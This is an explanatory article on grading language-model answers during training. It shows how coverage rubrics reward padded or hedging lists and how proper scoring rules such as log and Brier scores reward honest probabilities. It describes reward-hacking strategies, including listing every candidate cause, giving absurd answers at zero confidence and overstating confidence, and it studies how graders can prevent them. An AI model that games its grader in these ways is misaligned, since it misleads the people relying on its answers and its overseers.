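The answer also reveals little about the probabilities. With a penalty of 0.20 for each part listed, the repairer can infer from "the pump or the valve" only that each of those parts has a probability of at least 0.20 and that each of the others has a probability of at most 0.20. The answer would be the same whether the two probabilities were 0.60 and 0.25 or 0.41 and 0.40. A grader could narrow them down by repeating the question with many different penalties, but a single reward uses only one.

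### Penalties

Another repair is to add faults to the rubric. For the machine, the natural one is "names a part that did not fail".

The best answer depends on how the judge applies this criterion. Suppose a correct mention earns 1 point and an answer loses a total of v points if it names one or more wrong parts. Naming only the pump has an expected score of 0.60 − 0.40v. A list of two or more parts always includes a wrong one, so it always loses v, and adding more names doesn't increase the penalty. The best list is therefore all four parts, which scores 1 − v, and "the pump or the valve" is never the best answer. The model should list everything if v is below two thirds, name only the pump if v is between two thirds and 1.5, and stay silent if v is higher.

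Deducting v for each wrong part avoids this jump. It leads to the same answers as deducting v/(1 + v) for every part named, right or wrong. For example, a deduction of 0.25 per wrong part matches a deduction of 0.20 per part named.

Designers may end up with the flat version for sensible reasons. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a list of penalties that grows as new exploits appear. The model that maintains the list is told to keep it short and to reject any new penalty that is a special case of an existing one, because overlapping penalties punish one behaviour several times. Under that rule, "wrongly names the sensor" and "wrongly names the wiring" would probably count as one penalty.

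Ryu and colleagues tested several such repairs on the medical prompts. One added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and every claim correct. Another gave more weight to criteria about things to avoid. A third, called OnlineRubrics, added criteria at every training step by comparing the current model's answers with the original model's. They also tried dropping the rubric score and rewarding the model whenever a judge preferred its answer to the original model's.

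| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Standard coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage plus two general criteria | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Heavier weights on things to avoid | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| OnlineRubrics | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% |
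| Precision and recall combined | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The fixes that stayed within the rubric barely helped, perhaps partly because the penalty is flat. An answer of nine thousand characters almost certainly contains something unnecessary, so it already fails the general criterion, and adding another superfluous sentence doesn't lower its score further.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria so that they earn credit only together. This stopped the reward for naming alone. The same edit that had gained 7.3 points now lost 0.3. But suppose a group requires the report to name the failed part, explain how to confirm the fault and warn about the power. A report that names all four parts, gives a test for each and includes the warning meets all three requirements, and its expected reward still rises with each part it names. The paper's full method also attaches a failure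 clause to each group, a condition that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. A clause against naming several causes would stop the model from listing them all, but it would then have to make a single guess.

### Combining precision with recall

The last row of the table is the method that Ryu and colleagues propose, called FORK. It works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each and discards greetings, headings and the like.
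2. A judge decides which units help to meet which criteria. Each criterion has one credit, divided equally among the units that address it.
3. The judge sets a threshold, and a unit counts as necessary if its total credit reaches it.
4. The judge separately decides whether each unit is factually correct. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

Suppose a repair report has six true sentences. One names the failed part, two explain how to confirm the fault, one gives the power warning, and two describe the pump's history. The two sentences on confirming the fault split one credit, so the six credits are 1, ½, ½, 1, 0 and 0. With a threshold of ½, four of the six sentences count, so precision is 0.67. If the report meets every criterion, its recall is 1. Dividing the credit also discourages repetition, since ten sentences with the same warning would get a tenth of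 a credit each.

The reward is an F-score, a weighted harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1 this is the F1 score, and a larger β gives recall more weight. The report scores 0.80, and it would score 1 without the history of the pump.

FORK did much better than the repairs to the rubric. With β = 1.25 it matched the recall of the standard reward, 35.8 against 35.7, with nearly twice the precision and answers less than half as long. In science it won 61.5% of comparisons with the original model. Its lead over the reward for overall preference is firmer in recall than in win rates, which are close in the table. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, which of the two did better depended on the instructions to the judge. The necessity verdicts are the least reliable part of the method, because the training judge's verdicts correlated at only 0.53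 with the majority verdict of three leading models.

Sentence-level precision may not help with a disjunctive answer, though. "The pump, the valve or the sensor failed" is one sentence. If the valve failed, the sentence is true and helps to meet the criterion, so on a literal reading of the procedure it is both correct and necessary, and gets full precision and full recall. The guess "the pump failed" gets them only 60% of the time. Ryu and colleagues built their reward for padded essays, where it works, and did not test it on lists like this.

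To penalize a long list, the grader has to count each named part as a separate item. A list of s parts that includes the right one then has a precision of 1/s and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2/(1 + s). Mortier and colleagues show that a list's expected score is this number times the probability that the list contains the truth, and that finding the best list only requires comparing the most probable list of each size. For the machine, the expected score is 0.60 for naming only the pump, and 0.57, 0.48 and 0.40 for the most probable lists of two, three and four parts.

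So the model should write "the pump", exactly as it would if it were 99% sure, and the answer doesn't show its 40% doubt. Under F1, a second name is worth adding only if its probability is more than half that of the first, and the valve's 0.25 is below the 0.30 needed. F1 favours a list when the probabilities are closer. With 0.35, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.02, naming the three most likely parts scores highest, at 0.49. The best number of names also depends largely on β, which sets the weight on recall. With β = 1.25, "the pump or the valve" scores slightly higher than "the pump" on the original probabilities, 0.61 to 0.60.

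The last row below shows the result when the model states its four probabilities and the grader counts the names in the usual way. Under the strict rule, which Gupta and colleagues apply to single-answer questions, any extra candidate makes the answer a failure.

| Answer | Mentions | Price of 0.20 | F1 | F-score, β = 1.25 | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The pump" | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
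| "The pump or the valve" | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0 |
| "The pump, the valve or the sensor" | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0 |
| All four causes | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |
| All four causes with probabilities | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0 |

The distribution was the most useful answer for the repairer, but it scores worse than a bare guess under every fix in the table. Mentioning a cause with a 5% probability carries the same penalty as mentioning one with 60%. The probabilities don't affect any of these scores, so a model that swapped them, giving the wiring 60% and the pump 5%, would score the same.

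## How log and Brier scores charge for spreading probability

Weather forecasters faced a similar problem. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau noticed that they often found it easier to predict how a forecast would affect their grade than to predict the weather, so they might forecast something they did not expect. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a formula that removes the temptation when forecasters state probabilities.

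Suppose an answer gives the options in the outcome set the probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on. Let y be 1 for the option that turns out to be true and 0 for every other option. The Brier loss is

(q₁ − y₁)² + (q₂ − y₂)² + …

Lower Brier scores are better. The score is 0 if all the probability is on the true option and 2 if it is all on a false one. For a single yes-or-no claim, people often use just (q − y)², which runs from 0 to 1.

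The log score is ln q, where q is the probability given to the true option. It is 0 when q is 1 and negative otherwise. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace it to the statistician I. J. Good. *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1952, reprinted 1992) suggests a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates and mentions a connection with information theory. Apart from its sign and units, the log score is the information measure −log₂ P applied to the event that happened.

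If the model reports its four probabilities for the broken machine, its score depends on which part the repairer finds broken:

| Part that failed | Probability | Log score | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.235 |
| Valve | 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.935 |
| Sensor | 0.10 | −2.30 | 1.235 |
| Wiring | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1.335 |

If the valve is the correct answer, the Brier loss is 0.60² + 0.75² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.935. The grader can compute this from the report and the outcome, without knowing what the model believes.

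### Why a longer list costs something

Log and Brier scores discourage spreading probability because the probabilities must sum to 1, not because either formula has a separate penalty for naming many options. Under a mention-counting reward, a model can add the wiring to its answer without losing any reward. Under the log or Brier score, it can give the wiring another ten percentage points only by taking ten points from other parts, and its score is lower if one of those parts turns out to be the cause.

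The penalty is easiest to see when an answer spreads its probability evenly over n options, one of which is true. Each option gets 1/n, so the log score is −ln n. The Brier loss is (1 − 1/n)² for the true option plus (n − 1)/n² for the others, for a total of 1 − 1/n.

| Options | Mention-counting | Log score | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.39 | 0.75 |
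| 10 | 1 | −2.30 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1 | −4.61 | 0.99 |

When probability is split evenly across the options, doubling their number always lowers the log score by 0.69. The Brier loss levels off, so going from 10 options to 100 adds only 0.09.

### Why the honest report scores best

A penalty for spreading probability is useful only if it doesn't also push an uncertain model into a confident guess. Propriety rules this out. A scoring rule is proper if a model can't improve its expected score by reporting probabilities other than its real ones, and strictly proper if doing so always worsens its expected score. The log and Brier scores are both strictly proper.

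Write pᵢ for the model's real probabilities, qᵢ for the ones it reports, and Σ for a sum over all the options. The expected log score is Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ, which splits into two parts:

Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

The first part depends only on what the model believes. It is the score that even an honest model has to expect, because it does not know the answer. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is the penalty for misreporting. To see that it is never negative, use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ gives

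Σ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The left side is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, so the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only when every qᵢ equals pᵢ. (An option with pᵢ = 0 drops out of the sums, which can only strengthen the inequality.)

For the Brier loss, take one option at a time. With probability p the option is true and the squared gap is (1 − q)². Otherwise it is q². The expected gap is

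p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Adding up the options gives an expected loss of

(1 − Σ pᵢ²) + Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)².

Again, the first part is unavoidable. The second is the penalty, here the squared distance between the report and the model's beliefs.

For the machine, the unavoidable part is −1.03 for the log score and 0.565 for the Brier score. The table gives the expected scores of several reports when the probabilities the model actually assigns are 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

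| Report | Pump, valve, sensor, wiring | Log score | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | −1.03 | 0.565 |
| Somewhat too even | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | −1.13 | 0.620 |
| Somewhat too confident | 0.80, 0.12, 0.05, 0.03 | −1.14 | 0.625 |
| Even over three parts | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0 | −∞ | 0.70 |
| Even over all four | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0.75 |
| Certain of the pump | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −∞ | 0.80 |
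| Pump and wiring swapped | 0.05, 0.25, 0.10, 0.60 | −2.40 | 1.17 |

The even spread over three parts is one way to put numbers on "the pump, the valve or the sensor". Its expected log score is minus infinity because it gives the wiring zero probability, and there is a 5% chance that the wiring failed. Swapping the probabilities of the pump and the wiring did not change the score from a grader that counts names, but it gives the highest Brier loss of any report in the table.

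These are averages, so a dishonest report can still score better in a single case. If the sensor failed, the even spread over four parts scores −1.39 and the honest report scores −2.30. Under the Brier loss, the even spread does better whenever the pump is not the cause. But the pump is the cause 60% of the time, and then the honest report has a loss of 0.235, compared with 0.75 for the even spread. On average, this advantage outweighs the honest report's larger losses in the other cases.

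Now suppose the model has no information about which part failed, so its actual probability for each of the four is 0.25. Reporting those probabilities is honest and gives the best expected score under both rules. If the model instead reported 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, which would overstate its information, its expected log score would fall from −1.39 to −1.80 and its expected Brier loss would rise from 0.75 to 0.935. Both rules therefore penalize spreading probability only when the spread exceeds the model's actual uncertainty.

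Uncertainty still lowers the expected score, to −1.03 for the well-informed model and −1.39 for the uninformed one. The uninformed model can close the gap only by learning more. A mention-counting reward gave it no reason to open the maintenance log, but here reading the log raises its score by 0.35 on average (if the parts fail equally often overall and the log usually narrows the possibilities this much).

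Brier made the same point with ten forecasts of rain. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and the forecasts had an average loss of 0.19. Stating a 30% chance of rain every time would have matched the overall frequency but produced an average loss of 0.42. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time would have been right seven times but produced an average loss of 0.60. A forecaster without any skill should therefore state the long-run frequencies, and one with some skill should depart from them. Brier warned that forecasters would gain nothing by trying to game the score with unjustified zeros and ones.

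Because the unavoidable part varies from question to question, scores are comparable only on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that a better average in one place or season may only mean that the weather was easier to predict. Likewise, a model that averages −0.5 on simple machines may be worse at diagnosis than one that averages −1 on complicated ones.

### The general recipe

The log and Brier scores are two of infinitely many proper scoring rules. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) recounts that McCarthy characterized the proper rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and that meteorologists, economists and psychologists developed them into a general way to assess forecasts during the 1970s. In 1971, Leonard Savage made them a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. Gneiting and Raftery later made Savage's result rigorous and extended it to almost any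 kind of outcome.

A graph can show this result for a yes-or-no claim, such as "the pump failed". Its curve gives the score that an honest forecaster expects at each probability p from 0 to 1. For the one-claim Brier loss with its sign reversed, the curve is −p(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and dips to −0.25 in the middle. Reporting a probability q selects the tangent to the curve at p = q. The tangent's height at p = 1 is the score if the claim is true, and its height at p = 0 is the score if the claim is false. For q = 0.60, these heights are −0.16 and −0.36, which match the sign-reversed losses −(0.40)² and −(0.60)².

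A forecaster who believes p expects a score equal to the chosen line's height at p. Because the curve bends upwards, each line lies below it except where they touch, so the best choice is the line that touches the curve at p. Any curve that bends upwards everywhere gives a strictly proper rule. If part of the curve is straight, several reports share the same line, and the rule is proper but not strictly proper.

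### When the probabilities need not sum to 1

The last step of the proof for the log score used the fact that the probabilities sum to 1, which makes Σqᵢ − Σpᵢ equal zero. A grader can accidentally drop this constraint by asking for a separate probability for each possible cause, such as pump failure or valve failure, because those answers need not sum to 1.

The model can then give all four parts a probability of 1 and get a perfect log score of ln 1 = 0, whichever part failed. Like mention-counting, this rewards the model for listing every part.

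The Brier loss still penalizes assigning probability 1 to all four options. The true option adds nothing to the loss, but each of the three false ones adds 1, for a total of 3. The Brier proof doesn't require the reported probabilities to sum to one, because it treats each option separately and each term is smallest when q equals p. However, the grader must include the terms for the false options. If it calculated only (1 − q)² for the true option, assigning 1 to all four would again get a perfect score.

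The grader can repair the log score by dividing the reported numbers by their total, which turns four ones into four quarters and gives a score of −1.39. It can also treat each option as a separate yes-or-no question, adding ln q for the true option and ln(1 − q) for each false one.

Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, needed a repair because they scored the probabilities that a reader model took from a text, and their reader judged each candidate answer separately. They subtract a penalty for the distance between the total and 1. Leaving out a constant that doesn't affect the argument, the reward is

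ln q − λ |1 − Σqᵢ|,

where q is again the probability of the true option. They prove that this reward is strictly proper if λ is above 1, even though the reports no longer have to sum to 1. The proof goes as follows:

1. Let Z be the total of the reported probabilities. The honest report has Z = 1 and pays no penalty.
2. If a dishonest report also has Z = 1, it pays no penalty either, and the ordinary proof for the log score shows that it does worse.
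3. If Z is not 1, the report's expected score falls short of the honest one by at least −ln Z + λ|1 − Z|. This follows from the log-sum inequality, a standard result that extends the KL argument to numbers with different totals.
4. If Z is below 1, both terms are positive, so the report does worse.
5. If Z is above 1, the shortfall is at least −ln Z + λ(Z − 1). This is zero at Z = 1, and its slope, λ − 1/Z, is positive from there on, so the report does worse again.

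In theory, a weight of λ = 1 is enough, because ln Z is less than Z − 1 for every Z other than 1. But at that weight, scaling all the honest probabilities up by 10% lowers the expected score by only 0.005, compared with 0.105 when λ = 2. Band and colleagues found that training with the penalty led to probabilities that sum to 1.

If the weight λ is below 1, the score again rewards listing possible answers. The best report divides each honest probability by λ and caps the result at 1. At λ = 0.2, it gives the pump and the valve 1 each, the sensor 0.50 and the wiring 0.25. Its expected score is −0.49, compared with −1.03 for the honest report. The model claims to be certain of every part whose honest probability is at least λ, and it would name the same parts if a mention-counting grader subtracted λ for each name.

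### Does it matter where the other half goes?

When the probabilities sum to 1, the honest report is best under both the log and Brier scores, so the choice between them affects only how inaccurate reports compare with one another. That choice still matters because no model's probabilities are exactly right.

Suppose two answers each give the true cause a probability of 0.50. The first puts the remaining 0.50 on a single wrong cause, and the second splits it over ten wrong causes at 0.05 each. Both answers have a log score of −0.69. The Brier loss is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 for the first and 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275 for the second.

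The log score is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability of what happened. As *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) notes, Bernardo proved in 1979 that every rule that is both proper and local is equivalent to the log score. (With only two options the distinction disappears, since the probability of one fixes the other.)

Bernardo thought that a scientist's conclusions should be judged only by the probability they gave to the truth, a property called locality. Gneiting and Raftery call this debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have also wanted credit for near misses. Neither a local rule nor the Brier loss gives that credit. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, favors locality and recommends including the log score in every evaluation of probabilistic forecasts, partly because it translates directly into probabilities and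 bits.

The Brier loss is higher when an answer splits its probability evenly between the true cause and one wrong cause than when it spreads the wrong half over ten causes. This difference matters to the repairer. With one wrong cause, the repairer has to choose between the two at random, so the repair takes 1.5 replacements on average. With ten, the true cause is clearly the most probable, so the repairer replaces it first.

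But the same feature can give a better Brier loss to an answer that gave the true cause a lower probability. If one answer gives the true cause 0.33 and spreads the rest evenly over ten others, its Brier loss is 0.494. That is slightly better than the 0.50 for a second answer that gives the true cause 0.50 and a single rival the rest. The log scores are −1.11 and −0.69, so the log score favors the second answer. Someone who only wants to know what to try first may prefer the first answer, because it puts the true cause well ahead of the others, but someone betting on the true cause would prefer the second.

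### Zeros and small probabilities

The log and Brier scores differ most when an answer gives the truth almost no probability. On a question with two options, lowering the probability of the truth from 1% to 0.01% moves the log score from −4.61 to −9.21, while the Brier loss rises only from 1.960 to 2.000.

The log score rewards keeping a little probability on everything that could conceivably be true. Suppose the model reports 0.63, 0.26, 0.11 and 0 for the machine, with the 0 on the wiring. Its expected log score is minus infinity. Moving one percentage point from the pump to the wiring raises the score to −1.07, close to the −1.03 expected from an honest report. The same change barely affects the expected Brier loss, which falls from 0.569 to 0.567.

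Researchers have long disagreed about whether the log score's severe penalties are desirable. According to *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Selten objected in 1998 that the log score has no lower limit and reacts too strongly to small changes in the forecast. Giving a single right answer a probability of zero can spoil an average over thousands of questions. Band and colleagues trained with the log score but did not use it to evaluate their models, because human and simulated readers sometimes gave the right answer a probability of zero.

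*The problem with the Brier score* makes the opposite complaint, that the Brier loss is too lenient about zeros. If an event happens one time in ten, a forecaster who always says 0% has an expected loss of 0.100 on the one-claim form, while one who always says 25% has an expected loss of 0.1125. The forecaster who calls the event impossible therefore gets the better score. The paper concludes that nobody should rely on the Brier score to choose between two forecasts.

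That conclusion goes too far. The example does not count against propriety, because an honest forecast of 10% has an expected loss of 0.09, which beats both of the others. The conclusion also depends on 0% being obviously the worse error. The Brier loss measures error in percentage points, and on that measure 0% is closer to 10% than 25% is. The log score is much closer to measuring error as a ratio, which makes 0% infinitely far off.

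*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) shows that, on a yes-or-no claim, the Brier loss penalizes a small error by the same amount wherever it occurs. Stating 52% when the true figure is 50% adds 0.0004 to the expected loss, and so does stating 1% when the true figure is 3%. Under the log score, the same errors add 0.0008 and 0.0132, so the penalty is about 16 times as large for the error near zero.

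The log score also treats errors in opposite directions differently. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that if two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount, the more cautious one gets the better log score. For a claim that is true 90% of the time, stating 99% instead of 90% raises the expected log penalty nearly five times as much as stating 81% does, whereas both raise the expected Brier penalty equally. This asymmetry also matters for rare disasters. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the rules for an event with a probability of 0.001, and suggests that the Brier score may suit tasks in which overconfidence is less dangerous. At that probability, a forecast of 0.0001 raises the expected log penalty more than five times as much as a forecast of 0.0019, although both are off by 0.0009.

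### Small repairs that break propriety

One way to avoid infinite penalties is to put a floor under the log score, for example by treating every probability below 0.001 as 0.001. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains language models to forecast events, proves that the floored score is no longer proper. If an outcome has a probability below the floor, the forecaster can report 0, receive the same penalty if the outcome occurs, and assign that probability to other outcomes.

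With two outcomes, the gain from overstating confidence under a floored log score is tiny, but it grows when many unlikely answers are possible. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.50 and 500 others 0.001 each. Reporting those probabilities has an expected score of −3.80, while claiming certainty in the leading answer has a better expected score of −3.45. The floor can therefore reward the confident guess that the rule was meant to prevent. The Brier loss avoids this problem because it is finite without a floor.

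Meteorologists often rescale scores into skill scores, which show how much of the gap between a reference forecast and a perfect one the forecaster has closed. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, however, Murphy showed in 1973 that the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows. A sum of proper scores is still proper, so a grader can add scores across many questions or combine the log and Brier scores.

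### The decisions behind a score

A more principled way to choose between the rules is to consider what readers will do with the probabilities. Many decisions depend on whether a probability exceeds some threshold. A repairer might open the wiring cabinet if there is more than a 1% chance of a dangerous fault inside, but order an expensive new pump only if the current one is more than 70% likely to be broken.

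Schervish showed in 1989 that, under mild conditions, a proper rule for a yes-or-no claim is a weighted sum of the losses from deciding whether to act at a given probability threshold, taken over every possible threshold. According to Gneiting and Raftery, the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score gives a threshold t the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50% and about 101 at 1%. The log score therefore suits readers who act on small chances of serious harm. It heavily penalizes a probability of zero for a true claim because that zero misleads all of these readers.

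The thresholds also show how a proper rule does more than penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a higher expected score than "I don't know" only if the model's confidence is above t.

If we ask the same question at every threshold t from 0 to 1 and multiply the points at each threshold by 1 − t, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that states a confidence of q, such as 60%, in effect answers at every threshold below q and abstains at every threshold above it. Its points add up to q − q²/2 if the answer is right and to −q²/2 if it is wrong. The first total equals ½ − ½(1 − q)². Apart from that ½, which does not depend on q, both totals are the one-claim Brier loss multiplied by −½.

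### Accuracy and the raw probability of the truth

Plain accuracy, the more familiar of two other ways to grade a distribution, gives 1 point if the option with the highest probability is the true one. This reward is proper but not strictly proper by Gneiting and Raftery's analysis. The honest report for the machine has an expected score of 0.60, but so does a report that is certain of the pump, and so does any other report that ranks the pump first. Accuracy therefore gives the model no reason to either state or misstate its doubt. Kalai and colleagues point out that it also never favours abstaining.

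The other natural idea is to score the model by the probability it gave to the truth, so that 0.60 on the pump earns 0.60 if the pump failed. Statisticians call this the linear score, and it is not proper. Its expected value is Σ pᵢqᵢ, an average of the model's beliefs weighted by its report. An average is highest when all the weight is on the largest number, so the best report is certainty that the pump failed. That report has an expected score of 0.60, compared with 0.435 for the honest report and 0.25 for the even spread.

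The linear score appears in training even when nobody has chosen it. Suppose a model answers "the pump" 60% of the time, "the valve" 25% of the time, and other things the rest of the time. If a grader gives 1 point for each right answer, the model's average reward on a question is the probability that it writes the right answer. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) treats these frequencies as a forecast and measures how well they match each answer's chance of being correct. Answering in proportion to its beliefs earns the model 0.435 on average, while always answering "the pump" earns 0.60, so training pushes it towards a single answer. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained on such a reward will be overconfident for this reason.

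What the linear score lacks is easy to see from the form of the Brier score that *Beyond Sharpening* uses, which is 1 minus the loss:

2q − Σqᵢ²

Here q is the probability given to the true answer, so the formula is twice the linear score minus a penalty for concentration. The penalty is 1 for certainty in one option, 0.435 for the honest report and 0.25 for the even spread. Spreading probability reduces both the penalty and the first term, and the two effects balance at the honest report. The spherical score, another proper rule, makes a similar correction by dividing q by the square root of Σqᵢ². It gives the honest report 0.66, certainty in the pump 0.60 and the even spread 0.50.

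A grader can correct the linear score even while looking at only one answer at a time. The model picks a part at random according to its stated probabilities, and the grader gives it 1 if the part is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave that part. "The pump" at 0.60 scores 0.40 if right and −0.60 if wrong. *SanSi* and *Narrow Decision Models* show that the average training step under this reward points in the same direction as a step that reduces the Brier loss. If the pump fails 60% of the time and the model gives it 0.60, the reward for "the pump" averages zero, and training leaves its probability unchanged. At 0.80 the average is −0.20, and training lowers the probability.

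## Training models to give several short answers with probabilities

The simplest way to use a scoring rule in training is to have the model write one answer with a probability, such as "the pump, 60%". The grader checks the answer against the outcome, then calculates the reward from the result and the probability.

### One answer and one confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, their reward is

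c − (q − c)².

The first term is the usual point for a correct answer, and the second is the one-claim Brier loss. "The pump, 60%" scores 1 − 0.16 = 0.84 if the pump failed and −0.36 if it didn't.

The first term doesn't depend on q, so for any given answer the model does best by stating its honest confidence, as the Brier loss is proper. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier loss at q = p is p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

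p − p(1 − p) = p².

A higher p always gives a higher p², so the model should also choose its most probable answer. For the broken machine, answering "pump" has an expected reward of 0.36, and answering "valve" has an expected reward of 0.0625.

Training on the Brier loss alone would not work, because a model could give a wrong answer such as "the moon" with a confidence of 0 and have no loss. Answering "the pump, 60%" has an average loss of 0.24, even if that answer is right 60% of the time. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods can be exploited this way because they rewarded only calibration.

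If the log score replaces the Brier loss, a model can again earn more by giving an absurd answer at 0%, even with the point for correctness. "The pump, 60%" has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while "the moon" at 0% gets 0. The absurd answer has the higher expected reward whenever the model's best guess has less than about a 65% chance of being right. A larger bonus for correctness lowers that threshold but never removes it, because the log score is unbounded. With a bounded rule, a large enough bonus removes the incentive to give an absurd answer.

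The main experiment used the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed neither, one or both of these, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Ordinary training on right and wrong answers gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03.

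The improvement carried over only partly to six other datasets, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. Most of the gain came from the reward, not the prompt. Prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

A single confidence still gives the repairer little guidance if the pump turns out to be fine, because "the pump, 60%" leaves out how the other 40% divides among the valve, the sensor and the wiring. Damani and colleagues agree that a complete distribution is sometimes more useful, but consider it generally impractical to list and score every possible answer when there are very many.

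They checked whether the model's confidences in separate answers were consistent. They sampled several answers to each question and added up the average confidence in each distinct answer. Only one answer can be right, so the total shouldn't exceed 1. On HotpotQA the totals clustered around 1, but on unfamiliar datasets they exceeded 1, which means the model put too much confidence in answers that contradict each other.

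### The answers left out

The same reward follows from the Brier loss for a full distribution. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained models to forecast news events without a list of possible answers. They assign probability 0 to every answer the model doesn't give. If the model gives one answer with probability q, the Brier loss is (1 − q)² when that answer is right and 1 + q² when it is wrong, because the true answer then has probability 0. Subtracting the loss from 1 gives 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, as in Damani's reward.

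One question asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025. The answer was India. Before training, the model answered South Korea with a confidence of 0.85 and scored −0.72. Partway through training, it gave the same answer at 0.60 and scored −0.36. At a later checkpoint, it gave another wrong answer at 0.30 and scored −0.09. The model never found the right answer, but its score improved because it was less confident in the wrong ones.

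At that last checkpoint, the model's written reasoning did mention India, along with China, the EU, Canada, Mexico and South Korea. A mention-counting grader would have given the passage full marks, but the Brier score gave it no credit because the model had not put a probability on India. Chandak and colleagues note that a forecaster should ideally report every guess with a probability above zero, but leave this for future work.

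The formula from the previous section, 2q − Σqᵢ², also applies to such a report, but q is now the probability given to the true answer, or 0 if the model didn't list it. If the model had added India at 0.20 to its wrong answer at 0.30, it would have scored 0.40 − 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.27.

If the model reports honest probabilities, its expected score is the sum of pᵢ² over the answers it lists. In the machine example, that is 0.36 for the pump alone, 0.4225 with the valve added, 0.4325 with the sensor and 0.435 with all four. Adding the wiring therefore gains at most 0.0025, and only if the model gives it roughly the right probability. Listing it at 25% would score 0.0375 less on average than leaving it out.

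This score also works when the model can't list every possible answer. If it leaves out a hundred answers that each have a 0.1% chance of being correct, its expected score falls by only 100 × 0.001² = 0.0001. The log score would be minus infinity if one of those answers were correct. The listed probabilities also needn't sum to 1. If the model assigns a 20% chance to answers it hasn't listed, the listed probabilities should add up to 0.80.

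Training on p² has a practical weakness on hard questions. A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected reward of only 0.0025, hardly better than the 0 for "Unknown" at zero confidence. In the forecasting experiments, the model trained with this reward answered "Unknown" in about 40% of samples. Chandak and colleagues then added an extra point for a correct answer, which raised the expected reward to p + p², or 0.0525 for the same guess. "Unknown" fell to about 4% of samples, accuracy rose, and the Brier score on the validation questions was no worse. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so the model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its actual confidence.

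### Lists with a confidence for each answer

A developer can train a model to produce lists of short answers with probabilities by training either the probabilities alone or the answers and probabilities together.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trains only the confidence a model states, not the answers it gives. The model first writes its answers, then rates its confidence in each from 0 to 10. The reward is the log score, ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence as a probability. Since the answers themselves aren't trained, the model isn't rewarded for adding absurd ones at zero confidence. The model decides how many answers to list, about 3.4 on average, and the reward neither encourages nor discourages a longer list.

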